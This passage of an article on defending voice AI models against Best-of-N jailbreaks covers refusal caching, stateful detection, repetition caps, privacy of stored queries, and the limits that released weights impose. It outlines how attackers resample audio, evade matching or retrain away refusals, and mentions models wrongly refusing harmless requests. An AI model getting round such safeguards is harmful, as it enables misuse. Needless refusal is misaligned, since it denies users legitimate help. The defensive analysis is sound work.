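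One way around this is to store only requests that the model refused or a guard blocked. This would store nearly all Best-of-N attempts but few requests for timers. When a new request closely matches a stored one, the service could repeat the earlier refusal instead of running the model again. The attacker would then lose the new random draw that makes another attempt worthwhile. No one has published a test of this design, and a copy that the system failed to match would still get a new draw.

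### Honest repetition

When a voice assistant mishears people, they repeat themselves, often louder or more slowly. The background noise may also change between attempts. A Best-of-N attacker makes the same kinds of changes on purpose.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a similar problem with images, where stills from a security camera can resemble an attack because they are nearly identical. The paper's system first finds groups of similar queries, then checks whether the classifier's outputs are correlated over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier results, which leaves a pattern that camera stills lack. The system kept false positives to at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier system.

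The second check would probably not help against Best-of-N. Each attempt is made without using earlier results, so the outputs would have no such pattern, and the attack would look much like the security camera.

The number of repeats is a more useful sign of an attack. Someone trying to set an alarm will probably give up after a few tries, while an attacker may need hundreds. The type of reply also helps, because a model that mishears a request usually gives a wrong answer or asks the person to repeat it, rather than refusing.

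Limits on repetition are hardest to apply when the model wrongly refuses a harmless request. The user has a good reason to try again, but a system that counts repeated refusals would treat the retries as evidence of an attack. If the service also repeats its first refusal, the user can't get an answer by speaking more clearly. People with strong accents or speech impairments could have this problem more often if the model misunderstands them more. A developer can measure the problem by having volunteers repeat harmless requests in noisy places and counting how often the system intervenes.

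### Privacy

Keeping a history of spoken requests creates a privacy risk, because a recording can identify the speaker and anyone talking nearby. Chen, Carlini and Wagner note the risk of storing queries for longer than necessary, and their encoder turns each query into a vector so that the system doesn't have to keep full copies. This also saves space, since a vector of 256 numbers takes about 500 bytes, while five seconds of uncompressed speech takes about 160,000.

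A vector is not anonymous, however. It may preserve features of the speaker's voice if the encoder was trained on sound, and it preserves what the person asked if the encoder was trained on meaning. One-way hashes like Blacklight's reveal less, but someone who can guess a request may be able to check whether its hash is in the history. Storing only refused requests reduces the amount of data kept, but those requests may be the most sensitive ones, such as questions about self-harm.

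Deleting the history of attempts sooner protects users' privacy better, but it also lets an attacker try again sooner. With a cap of 10 attempts per account, making 1,000 attempts from one account takes 100 days if the history is kept for a day and almost two years if it is kept for a week.

### Openly released models

Caps and monitoring work only while every request passes through a service that the defender controls. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computer, with no account to close and no record of failed attempts. A company that hosts the model can still limit its own customers, but an attacker can download the model instead.

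An attacker with the weights can also use more efficient methods than random repetition, such as computing noise for a particular recording or retraining the model to stop refusing. A developer therefore has to judge the risk before releasing the weights, assuming that attackers will have as many attempts as they want.
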